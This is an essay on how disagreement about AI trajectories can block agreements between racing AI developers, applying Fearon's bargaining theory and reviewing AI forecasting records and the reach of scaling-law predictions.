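# Uncertainties about AI trajectories that only building and deploying systems can resolve

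## Why disagreement about AI's future can prevent a bargain

People who build and govern AI disagree about where the technology is heading, and some of those disagreements may last until someone builds the systems in question. One concerns the returns to scale, or how much capability a developer gains from more computing power, more data and larger models. Another concerns takeoff speed, or how quickly AI capability grows once AI does much of the research that improves AI. Past trends and small experiments provide some evidence on both questions, but developers are still running the full-scale experiment.

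AI developers also compete with one another. An AI race is competitive development by rival companies or states, each trying to be ahead. It uses up money and talent and tempts the rivals to skimp on safety, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists several ways it could make war more likely. An agreement to slow down, or to share what AI development produces, might leave everyone better off, yet the rivals don't make one. Political scientists have spent decades on a similar question about war, which is why states fight when a settlement could leave both sides better off. One of their answers is that the two sides expect different futures.

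### Who would bargain, and over what

The United States and China are the obvious pair of states. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Two months later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI.

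Companies could bargain too. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, Miles Brundage pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if others did. A company with such a policy has at least admitted that its standards depend on its rivals'. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies issued a statement on "pacing the frontier", cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

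The parties might agree to limit development, for example through a ceiling on computing power, a common safety standard with inspections, or a moratorium on superintelligence, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues self-interested countries could want. Or they might agree to divide the gains from AI. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, thinks a division would have to cover power as well as material benefits, because many people and institutions want power for its own sake. Limits also affect how the gains are divided. A limit that freezes everyone in place gives the current leader a larger share of the future than one that lets the others catch up, so even a pure safety agreement puts some party at a disadvantage.

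### Fearon's puzzle

The standard treatment of failed bargains is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. It starts from the observation that war destroys things, so both sides would have done better to agree at the start to whatever settlement the war ends in. Even if each side expected to gain more than it lost, that doesn't explain why they didn't find a peaceful deal that was better for both.

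In Fearon's illustration, two people are dividing $100. Either can refuse to bargain and go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The settlement range is the set of agreements that every party prefers to fighting, or to racing on. Fearon showed that it always exists if there is some true probability that one side would win, neither side enjoys gambling, and the parties can divide the prize finely enough. He regarded the third assumption as safer than it sounds, since parties can use side payments, or even a lottery, to divide most things.

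The same arithmetic applies to a race. Suppose X and Y are competing for a prize worth 100, each loses 5 by racing to the finish, and both think X has a 70% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 65 to X (70 less 5) and 25 to Y (30 less 5), so both do better than racing if they agree to give X between 65 and 75 and Y the rest.

No bargain is possible if X puts its own chance of winning at 82% and Y puts X's chance at 58%. X will not accept less than 77. Y gives itself a 42% chance and values the race at 37, so it will not let X have more than 63. Each side will think the other is being greedy.

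In general, write p for X's estimate of X's chance, q for Y's estimate of that same chance, and a and b for what racing costs X and Y, all as percentages of the prize. X wants more than p − a, and Y will concede less than q + b. A settlement range exists when

p − q < a + b

or in words, when the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the joint cost of racing. In the example the gap is 24 and the joint cost is 10.

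Disagreement prevents a deal only if each side rates its own chances higher than its rival rates them, and the gap is large compared with the cost of racing. If X gave itself a 60% chance of winning and Y gave X 80%, the range of acceptable deals would be wider than if they agreed. If racing cost each side 15 instead of 5, a deal would again be possible, with X's share between 67 and 73, even though neither side had changed its mind about who would win. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) relies on the cost side of this condition when it argues that states would accept some risk of exposing secrets under a treaty on superintelligence because the treaty would be worth so much to them.

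A larger prize makes a bargain harder to reach. If winning is worth 1,000 and racing still costs 5 each, the joint cost is 1% of the prize, and a disagreement of two percentage points about the odds of winning can rule out every split. An AI race would fit this case if the winner gained control of the world, as some people expect, unless racing were also ruinous. Fearon doubts that winning would bring such control. In his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argued that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities will remain dangerous to invade even if the attacker has far better AI, so developing advanced AI first brings no sudden leap in classical military advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents arguments on both sides. The odds, the costs and the prize therefore all depend on disputed facts about AI.

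### Secrets, broken promises and open questions

If a settlement range nearly always exists, something must stop the parties from finding it or keeping to it. Fearon gave two main causes.

The first is private information, something relevant that one party knows and its rival does not. Telling the rival doesn't solve the problem, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and the other side knows it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. The two estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe its announcements, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it. An AI developer has a similar problem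 if it can prove its lead convincingly only by revealing the algorithm that produced it. Smarter negotiators would not necessarily help. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that such failures come from the parties' incentives, so general advances in AI may not remove them.

The second cause is a commitment problem, in which an agreement fails because nobody can hold a party to it later. In the earlier case where both sides put X's chance at 70%, suppose they sign a deal that gives Y 30. Development continues, and a year later X is so far ahead that it would win a race 95% of the time. Racing is then worth nothing to Y (5 less 5), so X can break the deal and offer Y almost nothing. Y can foresee this, so it prefers racing now, which is worth 25, to a promise of 30 that X will not keep. The bargain fails even though neither side has secrets and both agree on the odds. In Fearon's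 version, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger.

Shared uncertainty, where no party yet knows the answer to a question, differs from both and does not by itself prevent a bargain. In the 70% case, neither X nor Y knows who will win. Neither may know how steep the returns to scale are, and 70% may be an average over several futures that they can't tell apart. They can still divide the prize 70 to 30 and keep the 10 they would have lost by racing. If anything, their ignorance helps, because a party that dislikes risk will give up something to avoid the gamble, which widens the range of deals both would accept.

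Parties who fill the gap in their knowledge differently may fail to reach a bargain. They may have differing priors, which are different starting beliefs that do not come from different information. Whether reasonable people can have differing priors is an old dispute. Fearon followed the economist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same probabilities. On that view, the complexity of the world can't make fully rational leaders disagree. Fearon called it "entirely plausible" that real leaders disagree because they differ in how well they cope with complexity, but he treated this as bounded rationality, which was outside his theory.

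If private information were the usual source of disagreement about strength, leaders ought to lower their estimates of their own chances whenever a rival refuses to back down, since the refusal suggests that the rival knows something they don't. Fearon wrote that he did not know of one clear case of this in any international crisis, and he concluded that bounded rationality might matter more than private information in explaining such disagreement. The idea appears in later models. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) describes one by Smith and Stam in which two states begin with conflicting priors and fighting brings their estimates together.

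Disagreements among AI forecasters look a lot like differing priors. In the same 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps assumed that full artificial general intelligence was 15 to 30 years off, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Their definitions explain some of the gap, since Brundage left robotics out, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Neither based the forecast on private information that the other could have asked to see.

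When a negotiation breaks down, inspections can at least partly address private information, and enforcement can address broken promises. But even if X opened all its records to Y and a perfectly reliable enforcer held both to their promises, they might still disagree about what a system a hundred times larger would do.

### Fearon's theory applied to advanced AI

Writers who apply Fearon to AI have mostly kept to his two causes. Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, finds plenty of private information. Satellites can show roughly how much data-centre capacity a rival has, but outsiders have much more difficulty telling which algorithms run there and what the resulting models can do, particularly if developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. He worries more about commitment. He thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone would more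 likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could make it honour earlier treaties. A rival that expects this has a motive to strike first, even if it would happily accept a guaranteed share of the benefits. He proposes more transparency about capabilities, though he admits this could backfire by alarming the other side, and ways to make promises binding, perhaps by building AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others.

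*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) combines information failures with commitment problems. In its model, a state heading for such an advantage knows whether it would abuse it, but its rival does not and may start a preventive conflict out of fear. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the theory to conflict between humans and AI systems and finds the same two causes. But one of the problems he identifies, that AIs and humans analyse information differently, comes close to differing priors.

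Cotton-Barratt's account is broader and names three dangers. First, states keep many of their promises because they expect to deal with each other again and can punish cheating, but a state that pulled far enough ahead during a takeoff could escape punishment. Second, faster technical change would probably increase the amount of private information and its value. Third, leaders may misread their strategic position and hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair. This third danger is close to the 82-and-58 case, but he groups it with the errors people make under stress in a confusing world, and his remedy is to produce good analysis and spread it among decision-makers. That works if somebody has the right analysis. Neither he nor Delaney dwells on questions that nobody can yet answer, on which the two sides may disagree even after reading all the available evidence.

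### The argument for learning by racing

Events might close such a gap even if talk can't. Kreps defends a related idea in her chapter for the 2025 collection. She argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before general AI arrives, so a faster race could make the world more stable if rivals can see it reasonably well. Her main concern is uncertainty about what rivals can do and intend, which is a problem of private information. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is the hazard because it leads developers to cut corners.

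The argument that concerns open questions borrows from war, where battles can teach the two sides what a settlement should look like. It concludes that an AI race, wasteful as it is, can lead rivals to an agreement that they could not have reached by talking, and it needs five premises:

1. Only building and deploying AI systems can settle some of the questions on which the rivals' prospects depend.
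2. The rivals disagree about the answers, and would still disagree if they pooled everything they know.
3. Their disagreement is large enough, compared with the joint cost of racing, to leave no agreement that both prefer to racing on.
4. Racing produces evidence on these questions, and both sides see it.
5. The evidence brings their estimates close enough together for a deal before the race has done the damage that a deal would have prevented.

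## Which questions can be answered before building and which cannot

People sometimes assert the first premise, that only building the systems will settle a question, when nobody has tried very hard to answer it any other way. To check the premise, we need to know how much we can learn from evidence that is easier to get, namely past trends, theory, small trials and expert forecasts.

### When cheaper evidence is enough

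Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

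A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 changes nothing, because it was just as likely either way.

Suppose a government will sign a limit on the size of AI models only if it is at least 80% sure that a model a hundred times larger than today's could do most AI research on its own. It now puts the chance at 50%, or odds of 1, so reaching 80%, or odds of 4, requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 4. Researchers offer a cheap trial on small models that would succeed 60% of the time if the large model would have the ability and 40% of the time if it would not. Success has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise the government's estimate to 60%, while failure would lower it to 40%. The government wouldn't sign in either case, so the trial is useless for this decision. Building the large model might provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 and raise the estimate to 95%, but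 the government would get that evidence only after the model it wanted to prevent had been built.

A question needs the full experiment when no cheaper evidence has a likelihood ratio far enough from 1 to change the decision. Whether a question needs it can change from one year to the next, because somebody may invent a better trial. It also depends on how many trials the budget allows. Four successes in independent trials like the one above would multiply the odds by about 5, which is enough to change the decision. But trials on small models are seldom independent in the relevant sense, because if small models are a poor guide to large ones, all four may mislead in the same direction. Finally, it depends on how much error the government will tolerate, since a government content with 55% would have signed after a single success. Two rivals can therefore read the same results and disagree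 about whether a question is still open.

Sometimes the easiest way to answer a question about AI's path is to wait. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines* describes a slow path and a fast path for AI and lists signs that would be likely on one and unlikely on the other. On the fast path, AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, would come into wide use in 2026. On the slow path, pundits would still be announcing the year of the agent after 2030. Watching for such signs takes almost no effort, but only because companies are building the models. Building each model shows what it can do and gives some evidence about the next one. According to the essay, outsiders probably won't be able to see the most important sign, how far AI is speeding up AI research.

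### Four kinds of question

Questions about AI differ in what it takes to answer them:

1. Calculation questions. People can settle these with arithmetic, logic or existing data.
2. Extrapolation questions. Small experiments can answer these, because large systems follow the same pattern as small ones.
3. Scale questions. Here the full-size system may behave differently from every smaller one.
4. Choice questions. These have no answer until people act.

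A calculation can show whether AI developers use as much computation as a human brain, at least if one accepts a rough figure for the brain. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, estimates that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or 10<sup>24</sup> by the age of 30. The largest AI training runs passed that total around 2023.

Erdil thinks we can often extrapolate from trends to predict how AI will improve at tasks it can already do at some minimal level. The best-known tools for this are scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that link a model's error or score to the resources used to train it.

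Trends work badly for tasks that AI cannot yet do. Erdil's example is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and couldn't do. It doesn't include programming, mathematics or question answering, which dominated discussion of AI by 2025. For such tasks Erdil reasons from the brain instead. He thinks developers have the computing power but lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He supposes that the computation needed to find one lies somewhere between what developers have already used, perhaps 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and 10<sup>45</sup>, an upper limit for what evolution could have used, with every power of ten equally likely. If the total computation used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then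 says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, though he can't say by how much. Such a loose estimate can show that human-level AI by 2030 is a serious possibility, but it can't help a government whose decision depends on whether the chance is 15% or 40%.

The answers to some questions depend on what a developer chooses to do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the year's developments. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the danger that its models could manipulate people, and the median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In April OpenAI dropped the category from its safety framework, which no experiment on a model could have predicted, so the question was never answered. Forecasts can also change what people do. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting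 as a tool for making sense of AI* that if a forecast shows a risk to be high, people may take precautions, and then nobody can check the forecast of what would have happened without them.

### Questions that change kind

Expert readers used to judge whether a proof was correct, and a hard one could take them years. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. But Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and that by the next day independent mathematicians had used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. Better methods had made checking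 a proof a matter of calculation rather than judgment. Whether AI could find such a proof remained a scale question until somebody built a model that did.

Near the end of 2024, the best models solved 2% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. With scores so close to zero, forecasters had little to extrapolate from until OpenAI's o3 model reached 24%. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The next year was much harder to predict. In May 2026, traders were paying 20 to 23 cents for a contract that would pay a dollar if a model reached 90% that year (Struct, *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027*). By September, a model had reached 94% (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

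Forecasters often turn the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which looks like a scale question, into a choice question because that is easier to score. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's latest report on a panel it polls regularly, AGI counts as having arrived once more than half the panel agrees that it exists. An earlier tournament, scored in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, left the decision to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Such forecasts are easy to misread. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reported that the panel gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. But *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that the panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone could be sure that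 progress will be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

### How well people have forecast AI

Katja Grace has led large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2016 she asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander later graded the answers and found six median forecasts too early and six too late, which is about as good as one could hope. He then graded the 2022 survey and found that nine milestones had come sooner than the experts predicted and none had come later. ChatGPT appeared three months after that survey and reached five milestones that the experts had placed four to ten years away.

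Alexander suspects that many respondents had no real model of AI progress and named a number of years that sounded right for a task of that difficulty. Six years passed between the two surveys, and the typical predicted date moved back by three years. The answers also depended heavily on wording. The 2016 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when Grace asked about every occupation, the predicted date was 2138.

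*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, using mostly the same questions as a survey fourteen months earlier. The researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years sooner than in the previous survey. They expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd reports that by December 2024 the median had moved later, to about 2054, although AI had improved considerably in between.

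The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

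The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament collected numerical forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have answers. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* contains the panel's coding forecast from late 2025.

| Question | Median forecast or probability | Outcome | Error | Source |
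|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 | Too fast | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast | Epoch AI |
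| Score on Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow | Epoch AI |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow | Epoch AI |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high | Epoch AI |
| Score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed | Too slow | Forecasting Research Institute |
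| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Probably too slow | Forecasting Research Institute |

Since 2022, when people have wrongly forecast what AI can do, they have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. The largest errors were about abilities that AI barely had at the time of the forecast. Todd says his own forecasts were wrong because he hedged between an older trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and because he forgot that a test score rising from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one rising from 10% to 20%.

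Forecasts that depend on what people and institutions do have a more mixed record. Forecasters expected the public to worry about AI sooner than it did, but they badly underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Famous people have often predicted changes too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions, including one that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its tally is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

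A forecast with a steady bias can still be useful, because readers can correct for it. But the bias in expert surveys has not been steady. Someone who checked the 2016 survey would have found no bias to correct, and would then have trusted the 2022 survey too much.

### Whether forecasting is underused

Sempere, who belongs to a forecasting group, gives several reasons to expect little from long-range forecasts of AI. Forecasters improve by checking their predictions, which they can't do often when each one takes decades to resolve. They may also learn the wrong lesson from short-term questions. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will take 50 years on average to happen, and until it does, the forecasters who say 0% will have the better record. Bayes' rule doesn't help if nobody has thought of the right hypothesis, and Sempere suspects this is common in AI, where most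 observers failed to foresee large language models.

The 2022 tournament supports him on one point. Participants who did well on the short-run questions didn't favour any particular view of the long-run risks, so their records can't be used to decide whose long-run view to trust. Those views can differ widely. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. In odds these are about 1 to 4 and 1 to 832, so the sceptics would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the worried group's starting estimate. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most, which is a sensible way to find out whether anything short of the full experiment could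 lead them to agree.

People neglect the forecasts that work. Sempere complains that AI forecasters predict things like the number of research papers on language, which don't bear on any decision, although modern forecasting tournaments grew out of an effort to make American intelligence reports more useful. Combining forecasts also helps. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, though it did no better than extending the current trend. Rivals who disagree about next year's models could learn a lot from a forecasting tournament before concluding that only a race will settle their disagreement.

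Forecasting has also become much cheaper as AI programs have nearly caught up with professionals. In a contest reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the spring of 2025 the gap was 20 points. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that researchers still need to learn how well the programs do on unusual questions, including conditional ones, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Rivals considering a deal need conditional forecasts, because each has to compare what would happen if they signed with what would happen if they kept racing.

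## How far the returns to scale can be predicted

Of the open questions about AI, the returns to scale look like the easiest to answer at low cost. A developer can estimate what a larger model would be like by training a series of small ones and measuring how they improve with size. Researchers can now use this method to forecast one measure of a model's quality far ahead. It is much harder to forecast what the model will be able to do, which matters more to rivals deciding whether to race.

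### What a scaling law predicts

At each point in a passage, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

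The usual scaling law for loss is

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

L is the loss on text the model has not seen. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N<sup>a</sup> is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>b</sup> is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

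Suppose a and b are both 0.3, so a tenfold increase in N or D halves its term. A model with a loss of 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.1 would improve to 1.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.9 if it had ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Training takes computing power of roughly 6 × N × D, so this improvement would take a hundred times as much. The next hundredfold increase would bring the loss down only to 1.8, and no increase would bring it below 1.7.

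To predict the loss of a large training run, a developer trains many small models with different values of N and D, measures their losses, fits the formula's five constants to the results, and then puts in the large model's N and D. The developer must choose the small models' settings carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they had searched for good hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as how far to adjust the model at each step. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

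Small models need this search because they are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tunes every model lightly will therefore underestimate the small models most and fit the wrong curve. A thorough search is practical because the smallest models train in under an hour on a single graphics chip.

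Poor methods for predicting returns to scale have caused expensive mistakes. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls predictably as scale increases over many orders of magnitude. They also concluded that developers with more computing power should increase parameters much faster than data, and the language models that followed had too little training data for their size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Other researchers later traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count and how to tune models of different sizes.

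In the best-known success, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth. These forecasts worked well for most of the problems, but OpenAI had first excluded the 15 hardest, which its small models solved too rarely to give a usable trend.

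### From loss to abilities

Governments and companies care whether a model can write reliable software or design a weapon, not whether its loss is 1.9 or 2.1. Loss is a poor guide to these abilities because it is an average over all kinds of text.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that on 18 of them (39%), scores followed a simple curve as loss fell. On the other 28, scores were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

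Some of this irregularity came from how researchers ran the tests. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them gave different results there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose smoothly in one study but went up and down in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too alike, while the other found one with a wider range of models. Better experiments might well raise the 39%, but until they do, a forecaster has to check each task separately.

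Loss is more useful to developers than to outsiders. According to Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper, models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if nobody could have predicted those abilities. A developer choosing between two designs can therefore pick the one with the lower loss, but this finding doesn't help a government predict which abilities will come with that loss.

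### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. A stricter definition also requires the ability to appear abruptly and unpredictably. Many reports of emergence came from tests on which models of several sizes scored close to zero and larger ones did well.

In 2023 the computer scientist Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring method produced most of these jumps. Suppose an arithmetic answer has ten digits and a model gets each digit right independently, with the same probability. At 50% per digit, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. If accuracy per digit rises steadily, scoring only whole answers shows almost no progress and then a jump, while giving credit for each digit shows steady improvement. *Is the Scaling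 Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) recounts that the jumps in GPT models' arithmetic disappeared when Schaeffer's group gave partial credit, and that the group could create similar jumps in models that process images by choosing a harsher measure.

This explains many jumps well, but it doesn't make abilities easy to forecast. Some jumps remain even when researchers use measures that give partial credit, and people usually need the whole answer to be right. If a task takes a hundred steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed 37% of the time, and one that manages 99.5% will succeed 61% of the time. In this case, a forecast that is off by half a percentage point on the accuracy of each step will be off by 24 points on the success rate for the whole task.

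Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the strong scaling hypothesis, that unexpected new abilities appear as computing power grows, is untestable as it stands, because its supporters don't say which abilities will appear or when. They distinguish it from a weak hypothesis, that loss falls along a power law as computing power grows, which is testable because the loss could stop falling.

A race to build larger models can settle a disagreement about the returns to scale only if each side has said what it expects a particular model to do. If one side predicts only that a decisive ability will appear at some unspecified scale, no training run can prove it wrong, because the ability might still appear with the next one.

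### How far ahead the forecasts reach

Researchers have found better ways to forecast abilities, mainly by using more information than the average loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network forecast the model's scores on 66 tasks for the rest of that run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the model's true future loss. The network also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters. But a forecast from the first fifth of a run to its end covers only a fivefold increase in computing power, with no change in the model's size.

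Another method helps when scores are still near zero, the problem that made the FrontierMath results so hard to foresee in 2024. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models an expert's written solution and measured how well they predicted each piece of it. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the right next step. They combined several such measures to rank 18 models on six hard benchmarks, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of 0.36. In a separate test, they forecast scores across an 18-fold increase in computing power with about half the error of existing methods.

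In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested when forecasts fail. They hid the results of the model trained with the most computing power in a family of eight, and tried to predict how many school mathematics problems it would solve. The forecasts were reliable as long as they included a model trained with at least about a hundredth of the hidden model's computing power. When they used only smaller models, the error grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

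Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether forecasts also go out of date. They collected scores for about 7,000 versions of models, estimated the score that only the best 2% exceed at each amount of computing power, and checked the estimate against models released in the following months. The estimate held up on four of six benchmarks, where the share of newer models scoring at or below it was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding it. The test was fairly forgiving, because a flat line that ignored computing power missed the intended share by an average of only 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve. The researchers also left out newer models that had used more computing power than those in the original fit, so they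 did not test whether the relationship extends to larger models.

| What people forecast | How far ahead in computing power | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss of GPT-4 | 10,000 times | Accurate | OpenAI |
| GPT-4's success on selected programming problems | 1,000 times | Mostly accurate | OpenAI |
| School mathematics problems solved | About 100 times | Reliable to that point, unreliable beyond it | Schaeffer and colleagues |
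| Scores later in training | 18 times | About half the error of other methods | Patel and colleagues |
| Scores on 66 tasks later in the same run | 5 times | Average error of 2 points | Hu and colleagues |
| Top scores of later models | Same computing power | Stable on four of six benchmarks | Zhang and colleagues |

Forecasts of abilities have covered a much smaller increase in scale than the forecast of GPT-4's loss. The main exception is OpenAI's forecast of performance on programming problems it selected. The other ability forecasts work only up to about a hundredfold increase in scale.

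### Two curves that fit the same data

More small experiments will not always extend that range. Suppose a developer has tested models at 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power on 1,000 hard questions, and wants to know how a model with 10,000 units would do. Two curves are consistent with the results:

- On the open curve, the odds of answering a question correctly start at 0.01 and triple with every tenfold increase in computing power.
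- On the capped curve, only a fifth of the questions are within reach of this kind of model. The odds of answering one of those start at 0.052 and rise 3.68 times with every tenfold increase, while the remaining questions stay out of reach at any scale.

| Computing power | Open curve | Capped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tested) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 (tested) | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 100 (tested) | 8.3% | 8.3% |
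| 1,000 | 21.3% | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 44.8% | 18.1% |

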